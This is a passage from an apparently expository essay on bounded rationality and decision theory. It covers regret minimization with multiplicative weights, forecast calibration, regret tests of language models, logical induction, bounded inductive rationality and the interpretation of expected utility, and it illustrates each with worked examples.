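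Russell and Subramanian give up expected utility in their main version of the asymptotic definition, where V* is the value in the worst environment. Ranking programs by their worst case conflicts with independence. If one program scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse, both have a worst case of 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected score of 0.5 in each environment. Russell and Subramanian report almost identical results for their average-case version, which keeps expected utility but requires a probability for every environment. The worst-case version requires only a list of possible environments.

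## No-regret learning and calibration

If an agent makes the same kind of decision many times, a designer can judge it by two standards without listing the possible environments or assigning them probabilities. The agent has low regret if it does almost as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies. Its forecasts are calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. Some programs meet these standards whatever happens, even if their prior (the credences they start with) is badly wrong.

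### Regret and multiplicative weights

Suppose an agent can follow any of N strategies in each of T rounds. After each round, it learns how much every strategy lost, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its regret is its own total loss minus the total loss of the strategy that turned out best. A no-regret agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for every possible sequence of losses, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

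An agent that always follows whichever strategy has lost least so far can do much worse than if it had stuck to one strategy. Suppose strategy A loses 0.5 in the first round and B loses nothing, and after that they take turns losing 1, starting with B. The agent follows B in round 2 and loses 1. A is now ahead, so the agent follows A in round 3 and loses 1 again. It keeps losing 1 every round, while an agent that stuck to either strategy would lose only every other round. An adversary that knows an agent's deterministic program can always do this, because it can predict each choice and make that choice lose, so the agent has to randomize.

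The multiplicative weights algorithm, also called Hedge, does so in three steps:

1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. When the losses are in, multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate, and go back to step 2.

With the learning rate η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret satisfies

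regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For 10 strategies and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so a loss of 1 cuts a strategy's weight by about 4%. If one strategy's total loss is 100 lower than another's, its weight is about 73 times as large. The regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. With 1,000 strategies, the bound rises only to 186.

The proof, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give in full, follows the total weight, which starts at N. Let L be the agent's total expected loss and L* that of the best strategy. The final total is at least the best strategy's own weight, e^(−ηL*). But in any round where the agent expects to lose a lot, most of the weight is on strategies that do badly, so the total shrinks. An expected loss of ℓ in one round multiplies it by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Combining the two bounds and taking logarithms gives

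L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The learning rate above minimizes the right-hand side. An agent that doesn't know how many rounds there will be can lower η as it goes, which roughly doubles the bound. For large N and T, no method can guarantee regret noticeably below √((T/2) ln N) for all losses.

The algorithm resembles Bayesian updating, in which an agent multiplies its credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. But arguments that a Bayesian agent will learn usually assume that the truth is among its hypotheses, while the regret bound holds even if every strategy is bad. An agent using the algorithm also doesn't need to satisfy the expected utility axioms. It keeps choosing at random between strategies even when one has a better record.

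The method needs only one multiplication per strategy per round. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) shows that algorithms from many fields use the same idea. The method becomes impractical when the number of strategies is very large. The buyer with 300 yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰⁰ strategies. The bound over 10,000 rounds would still be only about 0.10 per round, but no computer could store a weight for every strategy.

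### Calibrated forecasts

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure calibration with a score. For each forecast p, let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecaster gave it, and r(p) the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. The score is

C = sum over all p of (n(p)/T) × (r(p) − p)²

A forecaster is calibrated if C approaches 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on half of all days and a 70% chance on the other half. If it rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 70% of the days in the second, then C is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005.

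Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If it rains every other day, a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated, and so is a forecast that alternates correctly between 0% and 100%. A stricter test also checks calibration on selected days. If the weather instead alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones, a constant 50% forecast passes the test on even days and on odd days, but fails it on days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains on those days.

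### Coherence or calibration

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Suppose that every day it names a temperature that it thinks tomorrow's maximum is exactly 50% likely to exceed. By its own credences, each day is then like the toss of a fair coin, whatever happened before. So it must be as sure that half the maximums will exceed its forecasts in the long run as it is that a fair coin will land heads half the time. The theorem covers any selection of days that someone makes before seeing their outcomes, such as all days with a forecast near 30%. However, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) finds that a coherent forecaster that doesn't learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated only in special cases.

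Dawid considered this certainty a problem for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no sensible forecaster would rule out being so. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days for which a program forecast a 30% chance of rain. It seems reasonable to lower the program's next 30% forecast to 20%. But that forecast already takes the program's record into account, so lowering it departs from the probability the program's prior implies, which is why Dawid calls recalibration incoherent.

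The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment on Dawid's paper, replied that a forecaster with a complete prior has already settled how to respond to every possible record, and so has no reason to change anything later. But Kadane noted that nobody could draw up such a prior, because it would have to anticipate all future data and discoveries. For a bounded agent, this point favours recalibration, because a bad record suggests that the agent has overlooked something. Its new credences can still satisfy the probability axioms on any given day, and conflict only with its earlier plan for revising them. Dawid saw no dilemma for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, since its users never thought it infallible and will modify it when it fails.

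Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent prior would be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. In the counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance is the forecast plus 50 percentage points. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance is 100% minus the forecast. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. Any forecaster that doesn't randomize is miscalibrated under this rule, whether or not it is coherent.

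Randomizing solves this problem, as it does for regret. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a randomizing forecaster can get its forecasts arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on every sequence. This holds even if the weather depends on the program and all its earlier forecasts, as long as it does not depend on the random draw that selects the current forecast.

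Their 2011 survey gives a short proof. Suppose the forecaster may only give multiples of 1/k. If it knows the process that generates the weather, it can round each day's true probability to the nearest multiple, which keeps its expected score below about 1/k over a long period. Because this works for any process, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some randomized method does equally well against every sequence without knowing the process. The proof doesn't yield a practical method, because even with 11 possible forecasts and only ten days, there are 11¹⁰²³ plans to randomize over. The 1998 paper gives an explicit algorithm.

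A program that knows nothing about the weather can therefore pass the test. According to Foster and Vohra, Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant program can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of rounds and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass. But this result ignores computing time. Fortnow and Vohra later devised a quick test in which the outcomes spell out a number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if it did not predict the correct factors, so an ignorant program can pass only if it can factor large numbers. So when a forecaster is bounded, passing a test can be evidence of knowledge.

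### Acting on forecasts

Calibration matters for decisions because of its connection to a stricter kind of regret. Swap regret is the most the agent could have gained by replacing each act a, every time it chose it, with another act φ(a):

swap regret = max over φ of the sum over t of [u(φ(aₜ), sₜ) − u(aₜ, sₜ)]

Here aₜ is the act in round t and sₜ is the state. Ordinary regret allows only rules φ that replace every act with one fixed act, as *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) notes.

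For the walker, taking an umbrella has utility 5, and leaving it has utility 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the walker takes the umbrella on 50 dry days and leaves it on 50 wet ones, the total utility is 250. Always taking it or always leaving it would have given 500, so the regret is 250. Doing the opposite each day would have given 750, so the swap regret is 500.

A walker who acts on calibrated forecasts avoids this. Suppose the forecasts are always either 20% or 60%. On the 20% days it rains 20% of the time, so leaving the umbrella has an average utility of 8, compared with 5 for taking it. On the 60% days, leaving it has an average utility of only 4, so taking it is better. In any decision, each act's average utility on the days with a given forecast matches the expected utility implied by that forecast. The act with the highest expected utility therefore also has the highest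 average utility on those days, and swapping it for another act would not have helped.

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) studied games in which each player chooses the best reply to calibrated forecasts of what the others will do. The players' behavior approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by replacing one action with another every time they would have played it.

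### Calibration for a particular decision

The computing time and data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of quantities being forecast. Suppose a shop forecasts demand for ten products, each as a whole number from 0 to 10. There are 11¹⁰ possible forecasts, about 26 billion. To be fully calibrated, each forecast the shop uses must match the average demand over the times it is used.

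But the shop may have only three delivery plans to choose from. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced decision calibration, which requires forecasts to be reliable only for the decisions that people will base on them. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) develops a later version. For each act, the average forecast must match the average outcome over the days when that act was the best response to the forecast. The shop would therefore check 30 averages, one for each combination of plan and product.

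These averages are enough to rule out swap regret if profit is a linear function of demand. A plan's average profit then depends only on average demand, so on the days when the shop chose plan A, each plan would have earned, on average, what the forecasts implied. Plan A had the highest forecast profit on those days, so the shop would not have earned more by switching to another plan on all of them.

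Profit is often not linear in demand. If the shop stocks 5 units and demand is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a forecast of 5 is right on average, but the shop sells only 2.5 units on average. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the method to many such cases, including piecewise linear functions, by assuming that the agent responds smoothly to forecasts instead of switching abruptly between acts.

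Forecasts that are good enough for choosing among three delivery plans may mislead a shop deciding whether to hire staff, so the designer has to know in advance which decisions the forecasts will inform.

### Replacing the common prior

Economic models often assume that everyone starts from the same correct prior. Foster and Vohra's survey proposed examining how far calibration could replace this assumption. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) does something similar for a principal, such as a regulator, that repeatedly sets a policy to which an agent, such as a firm, responds. The principal relies on calibrated forecasts and the agent's responses have low regret of a suitable kind, so neither needs a prior. The principal then does nearly as well as it could guarantee in a single round against an agent with some private information. The benchmark has to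 allow for private information because an agent with low regret may still know things that the principal doesn't.

Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior can't have different credences in an event if those credences are common knowledge between them. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace the shared prior with calibration conditions that are much easier to satisfy. Two parties, such as a doctor and a diagnostic program, take turns stating their forecasts. Each party's forecasts must be calibrated even within the set of cases where the other has just given a particular forecast.

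A calculation with squared error shows why they come to agree. If a forecast is calibrated in this sense and differs from the other party's last one by 0.1, its average squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 lower than that forecast's. The error can't fall by more than 1 in total, so at most a tenth of the conversations can continue past 1,000 messages with a disagreement that large. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) combines this approach with decision calibration, so the parties don't have to exchange forecasts of many quantities.

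These results show that some conclusions economists derived from Bayesian rationality follow from much weaker assumptions. But the results concern repeated interactions, whereas Aumann's theorem applies to a single conversation.

### What low regret doesn't guarantee

A regret bound limits only the total regret across all rounds. With 10 strategies and 10 rounds, it allows a total regret of 3.4, which averages about a third of the largest possible loss per round. Even over 10,000 rounds, it allows a few very serious mistakes, which matters if one is irreversible.

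The bound also depends on the strategies the designer included. If it rains every other day and the only strategies are "always predict rain" and "always predict no rain", an agent that is right half the time has no regret. Adding a strategy that predicts alternation would let the agent almost always be right. Adding strategies raises the bound only slightly, but the designer has to think of them.

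A more serious problem arises when the agent's acts influence what happens later, because regret is measured by comparing those acts with alternatives while holding everything else fixed. An example is Halpern and Pass's repeated prisoner's dilemma, played against an opponent who uses tit for tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each −3, and defecting alone gives the defector 5.

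| Agent's strategy | Payoff over 100 rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 |
| Always defect | −292 | 0 |

The cooperator has a regret of 200 because defecting against the opponent's 100 cooperative moves would have scored 500 instead of 300. But the opponent would not have kept cooperating if the agent had defected. Training an agent to minimize ordinary regret in this game would teach it to defect. A fairer comparison would use the moves the opponent would have made in response, but the agent doesn't observe those.

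### Language models as no-regret learners

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4 and several other language models. In each round, the model read the losses so far and gave a probability for each of two actions, without being told to minimize regret. On most sequences, including random losses and losses that followed a trend, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. In a 500-round test with random losses, GPT-4o saw only the running totals, and its regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for a version of multiplicative weights. The models also did well in repeated games, often with lower regret than the standard algorithms.

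GPT-4 easily handled the alternating losses that defeat a follow-the-leader agent, because it detected the pattern. It failed when Park and colleagues added noise to the pattern, and also when an adversary assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action the model gave the higher probability and 0 to the other. A model that puts 90% on one action then has an expected loss of 9 per round, while the better fixed action averages at most 5. There was no evidence in either case that regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

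These models are now far behind the best ones, so the measured rates are out of date. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still calls regret minimization an unsolved problem for current language models, but bases this on earlier studies.

Training can help. Park and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to minimize regret directly, and these succeeded in both cases where GPT-4 had failed. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to full language models by repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own lowest-regret decision sequences.

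Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, consider an agent that uses a language model to predict the next item in a sequence, then picks the best act given the prediction. If the sequence comes from the distribution the model has learned, the agent's expected regret is at most zero. But its choices are deterministic, so for some utility functions an adversary can cause it high regret in every round, however well the model predicts.

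The agent can again solve this by randomizing, choosing better acts with higher probability but not always choosing the best. This works even with a simple predictor that counts how often each outcome has occurred, starting each count at 1. After seven rainy days out of ten, for example, it gives rain a probability of 8/12. An agent that randomizes this way using these predictions behaves almost exactly like the multiplicative weights algorithm.

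Not every model gives low regret when combined with randomized choice, but Mohri and colleagues prove that a tiny change to the model's predictions is enough if it can use the whole history. A designer can therefore keep a model that predicts well and add protection in case its predictions are wrong. If the model can use only a limited number of recent rounds, a tiny change is not always enough. Giving the altered model a longer memory than the original solves this problem, and the regret per round then shrinks with the square root of the extra length.

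## Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality

No-regret methods rely on the agent learning, after each round, how its options turned out. With mathematical statements, the agent may learn the answer long after it needs a credence, or never. Logical induction sets a standard for credences under these conditions, bounded inductive rationality sets one for choices, and programs can meet both.

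### Credences as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's credences as prices. As in the Dutch book argument, a credence of 0.75 in a statement means the agent will buy or sell a $1 bet on it, called a share, for 75 cents. The agent sets new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values consistent with what the prover has established so far. The trader exploits the agent if, over time, these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and gains 50 cents a day from then on.

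A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose neither A nor B is provable but "A or B" is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the prover lists "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, because at least one of the statements must be true.

An agent is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. This requirement is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, because the agent may still lose some bets to a bookmaker who knows more mathematics. The criterion only forbids prices that let a polynomial-time trader make unlimited gains while risking limited losses.

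### How the algorithm finds its prices

The prices have to withstand infinitely many traders. The algorithm takes three steps each day:

1. Simulate the traders. It works through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding one a day, and scales down any trade that could take a trader beyond its budget.
2. Combine them. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the weighted trades add up to those of a single large trader.
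3. Set prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

The large trader's gains then total less than $1, so it does not exploit the agent. No trader on the list does either, because the weighted losses of all the others total at most $2, and the large trader would therefore exploit the agent if any trader on the list did.

The third step applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to an adjustment that raises the price of every statement the large trader would buy and lowers the price of every statement it would sell. If this adjustment is continuous, it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractional prices after another until one comes close enough.

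For this to work, traders must respond to prices gradually. One example is a statement that its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, it would profit at every price. But a trader that shifts smoothly from buying to selling must make no trade at some price in between, so the prices of such statements approach 50 cents. In a shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar example, in which a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how sure you are that, at ten tomorrow, you will be less than 80% sure of this very claim. Any answer well above or below 80% gives you a reason to revise it.

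### What follows from the criterion

If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price settles. A similar argument shows that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that provable statements get credence 1, refutable ones get 0, and the credence that one or the other of two provably incompatible statements is true equals the sum of their credences. A logical inductor thus approaches credences that no program can compute exactly. It does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, so even if every instance of a general claim holds, the agent need not become certain of the claim.

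A program can come to be right about every provable statement in the limit simply by waiting for each proof and then raising its credence to 1. Logical inductors also anticipate proofs. Take a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. Running it on input n proves the nth case but may take longer than anyone can wait. But the statement "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down. If the statement's price on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could profit repeatedly by buying a share and waiting for the proof. The price on day n therefore approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs take.

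The same approach applies to the digits of π. If no efficient method predicts distant digits better than chance, a logical inductor's credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

Calibration means that, among statements with a credence near 80%, the proportion of true ones approaches 80%, but this is guaranteed only if the proportion converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each block are all true or all false depending on an unpredictable digit. The sensible credence in each statement is 50%. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the statements so far are true, and if the next block of 10,000 is false, at least 90% are then false. On such sequences, the agent is guaranteed only to return to good calibration repeatedly. Its average error approaches zero if an efficient program can determine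 the earlier answers before the next credence is due.

### How slow it is

These results don't establish when the prices become accurate, and no program could calculate that in general. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement and every margin, a date after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the statement is provable. The price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, so for a small enough margin it would be outside the margin at some time after the date. A program could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for such a price, which is impossible.

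The algorithm is also impractical. To check one set of prices for m statements, it may have to consider 2ᵐ combinations of truth values, and it may check a vast number of price sets every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". The proof limits what each trader can win, but the limit is very loose. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is about $3.2 billion for trader number 20 with a budget of $10.

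### Promises, tests and records

A logical inductor has credences but doesn't make decisions. An agent could maximize expected utility with those credences, but it would then need credences about the outcomes of options it never takes, and nothing it observes would correct those. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by judging an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

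In each round, their agent faces a finite list of options. It picks one, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory uses five terms:

- An agent does not overestimate if its average estimate exceeds its average reward by an amount that shrinks to zero, or doesn't exceed it at all.
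- It rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate.
- A test of a hypothesis is a round, counted as a test, in which the agent takes the recommended option.
- The record of a hypothesis is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised in them.
- An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record falls without limit over the rounds in which it rejects it.

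A boundedly rational inductive agent does not overestimate its rewards and covers every hypothesis in a chosen class, such as all programs that run within a certain time. It may keep rejecting a hypothesis's attractive promises only if testing shows that they repeatedly fail.

The promises protect against unfair tests. Suppose half of all rounds are poor, offering a choice between 0.3 and 0.4, and half are rich, offering a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number, while another recommends 0.6 in rich rounds. An agent that tested the first only in poor rounds and the second only in rich ones would see averages of 0.4 and 0.6, and would prefer the worse hypothesis. But if the first hypothesis always promises exactly the reward its recommendation yields, its record never falls. The agent must then estimate at least 0.9 in almost all rich rounds, and it can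 earn that much only by taking the 0.9.

### A digit of π or a fixed sum

Suppose one option pays 1 if the binary digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ is a 1, and nothing otherwise, while another pays 0.6 for certain. Standard expected utility theory requires the agent to know the digit. Taking the 0.6 seems right for an agent that can't compute the digit, and the theory of bounded inductive rationality explains how an agent learns to choose this way.

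Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between the digit at position 2ᵗ and a guaranteed sum, which alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises exactly that amount. Because the sum always matches the promise, the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates are therefore eventually at least 0.4 in rounds that offer 0.4 and at least 0.6 in rounds that offer 0.6.

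A second hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent's estimate stays below 0.49 in rounds with a sum of 0.4, it keeps rejecting this hypothesis and has to test it. The agent can't pick out rounds in which the digit is 0, so the tests yield 0.5 on average. After 1,000 tests the record is about 500 − 490 = 10, and it keeps rising, so the agent must stop rejecting the hypothesis to cover it. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent's estimates are at least 0.5 when the sum is 0.4.

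The estimates now average at least 0.55, and because the agent does not overestimate, its rewards do too. Always taking the sum or always taking the digit would yield only 0.5 on average. To reach 0.55, the agent has to take the digit when the sum is 0.4 and take the sum when the sum is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It has learned to value the digit at 1/2 without computing the digit. The argument assumes that an agent with this much computing power can't predict the digits better than chance, which seems true but hasn't been proved.

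### An offer that depends on the choice

Logical omniscience can also produce a contradiction. Suppose an agent must choose between two options. The first pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows every logical truth knows which option its program will pick. If the program will pick the first option, the second is worth 1, so the agent should pick the second. If it will pick the second, that option is worth 0, so the agent should pick the first. Such an agent therefore cannot always pick the option it knows to be better.

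A boundedly rational inductive agent that faces this offer repeatedly learns to take the 0.5 in almost every round. The hypothesis "take the first option and expect 0.5" is always correct, so the agent's estimates are eventually at least 0.5, and its rewards have to match them on average. They could not if the agent often took the second option, which yields no reward whenever the agent takes it.

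This agent does badly by the standard of regret, since the second option would have paid 1 each time. An agent that can randomize unpredictably can achieve low regret here, but Oesterheld and colleagues deny that rationality should require low regret. In one of their examples, based on Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the agent picks it, and the second option always pays 0.25p more than the first.

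| Policy | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the first option | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always take the second option | 0.25 | 0 |

In this problem, an agent that minimizes regret earns a third as much as one that takes the first option. Boundedly rational inductive agents learn to take the first option, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a payoff of 0.75 turns out to be correct. Philosophers who think a rational agent should always take the option that pays more once the payoffs are fixed would reject this result.

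### Choosing by auction

An auction among the hypotheses produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty and receives a small allowance every round. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money.

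The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over 10,000 rounds the allowances add up to about 16, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.0016 per round on average. But the agent can be very slow to discover a good hypothesis. If hypothesis number 10 is the only one that recommends the digit of π, it can't outbid a sum of 0.4 until its own allowances add up to 0.4, which takes about 10¹⁷ rounds. With allowances of 1/(√n × i²), it would take about 430 rounds, but the limit on average overestimation over 10,000 rounds would rise to 0.033 per round. Hypothesis number 1,000 would still need about 40 billion rounds.

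The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would keep rejecting the hypothesis without ever testing it.

### What the agent achieves, alone and in games

The reasoning in these examples applies whenever an efficient program can identify an option that pays at least some known amount each time the agent takes it. The agent's average reward then eventually matches or exceeds the average of those amounts. The agent therefore can't keep losing money to a Dutch book. The same holds for lotteries whose expected rewards are easy to compute, and for options that only look random to the agent. When all its options are such lotteries, the agent learns to maximize expected reward, although no axiom about preferences requires it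 to.

In games between two of these agents, each eventually averages at least what it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Conversely, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem that two boundedly rational inductive agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this guaranteed amount. In a rescaled version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.8 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Lasting cooperation is possible here because defecting guarantees only 0.2, whereas agents that minimize regret end up defecting.

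But the theorem only shows that cooperation is possible, and almost constant defection is possible too. The proof also relies on a convenient choice of tests. Suppose both agents estimate 0.7, and a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 0.9. The agent tests it only when the other player also defects, so each test yields 0.2 and the hypothesis's record falls by 0.7. Defecting would have yielded 1 when the other player cooperated, but the definition of coverage allows the agent to skip testing in those rounds. If the tests came at random times and the other player usually cooperated, they would yield the promised reward on average, and the agent could not go on rejecting the hypothesis.

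### Reflective oracles

Neither of two similar agents can consider a hypothesis that fully simulates the other, because each agent needs more computing time than its own hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, the standard model of ideal prediction, has a related problem. It averages the forecasts of all computable sources of data, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, but the resulting predictor is not itself computable.

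A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that removes this gap. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 and then do the opposite, which would make either fixed answer wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so random answers are allowed.

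With such an oracle, a predictor can belong to the class of sources it averages over. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that this predictor learns rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, and the other bits follow no pattern. Earlier work had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. Kusum considers a rival that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The rival also belongs to the class, so the predictor can do worse than the rival by only a limited total amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description.

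The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, whereas logical inductors are guaranteed to be calibrated only under conditions on the feedback or the sequence. This is partly because Kusum's predictor sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast. The result is compatible with Oakes's proof that no coherent prior is calibrated on every sequence, because the weather in Oakes's counterexample depends on a sharp cut-off at 50%, while Kusum's test gives only partial weight to forecasts near the edge of a range.

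No actual machine can run this predictor. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, but here too a program can't determine when its guesses have settled.

### How much the two criteria require

Since programs can satisfy both criteria, "ought implies can" is no objection to them. But the criteria require very little at any given time. An agent can set absurd prices for a billion days and still be a logical inductor, if it is one from then on. Likewise, a boundedly rational inductive agent may value remote digits of π at 0.9 for its first billion rounds. No finite series of choices can violate either criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and say that no theory can determine in practice the odds at which an agent should bet on an open conjecture.

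*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) discusses programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Until a program finds such a proof, it has no basis for being more or less confident that the other will cooperate, and Levine suggests that logical induction could provide one. But if two programs meet only once, the logical induction criterion allows any credence. The case for relying on that credence would have to come from how the particular algorithm performs in limited time.

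Both criteria also depend on the class of traders or hypotheses that the designer chooses. If no hypothesis in the class recommends the digit of π, the agent may take 0.4 forever. A larger class imposes stricter requirements in the long run, but it takes more computing time and can delay the discovery of good hypotheses. Neither theory specifies which class suits a given machine. Bounded optimality addresses that question, which is about the best program for the machine.

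The agents also can't choose what they compute. A logical inductor can't direct its effort towards statements that bear on a particular conjecture. The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues covers only the reward in the current round, so it doesn't require an agent to give up a small reward now for a larger one later, even if the larger one is easy to foresee.

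## What an expected utility representation says about an agent's reasoning

The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues designed produces an agent that learns to maximize expected reward when its options are simple lotteries, but the agent never calculates an expected utility. On the as-if reading, this doesn't matter, because a utility function only summarizes choices. On the procedural reading, expected utility theory describes, or should guide, the reasoning behind a choice. On a realist reading, which falls between these two, credences and utilities are internal states that cause the agent's choices, whether or not the agent uses them to calculate an expected utility.

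### Utility as a summary of choices

The traveller's utility of 0.75 for Bangkok in the first section represents an indifference between Bangkok and a lottery, so it can't also cause that indifference. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended the as-if reading in 1948 with the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots can be predicted from equations that the player doesn't solve.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a modern defence of the view that decision theory makes no claims about the mechanisms behind choices. This lets the theory cover every consistent chooser. People choose out of habit, impulse or a sense of obligation as well as after deliberation, and the theory also fits many choices of rats and pigeons. Thoma adds that decision theory describes options in great detail, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one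 isn't late and there is enough left for a flatmate. People usually act on much simpler desires, such as wanting coffee, and it is implausible that they have a separate attitude to every detailed option.

On the as-if reading, telling an agent to maximize expected utility amounts to telling it to satisfy the axioms. This is because, as Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains, an agent that satisfies the axioms only has to act on the preferences it already has, and an agent that violates them has no utility function to maximize.

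### Utility as a cause

In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. In a 2012 working paper with the same title, they reason that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories refer to. They conclude that economists should accept that preferences and beliefs exist, because the best theories of economic choice refer to them.

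Expected utility theory can describe an agent's mental states even though economists observe only choices, because the evidence for a theory is different from its subject. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to find out how people lived. Utilities and credences are mathematical functions in a model, but they can still represent mental states. Dietrich and List are functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief if its role is to represent the world to the agent, and a preference if its role is to direct action.

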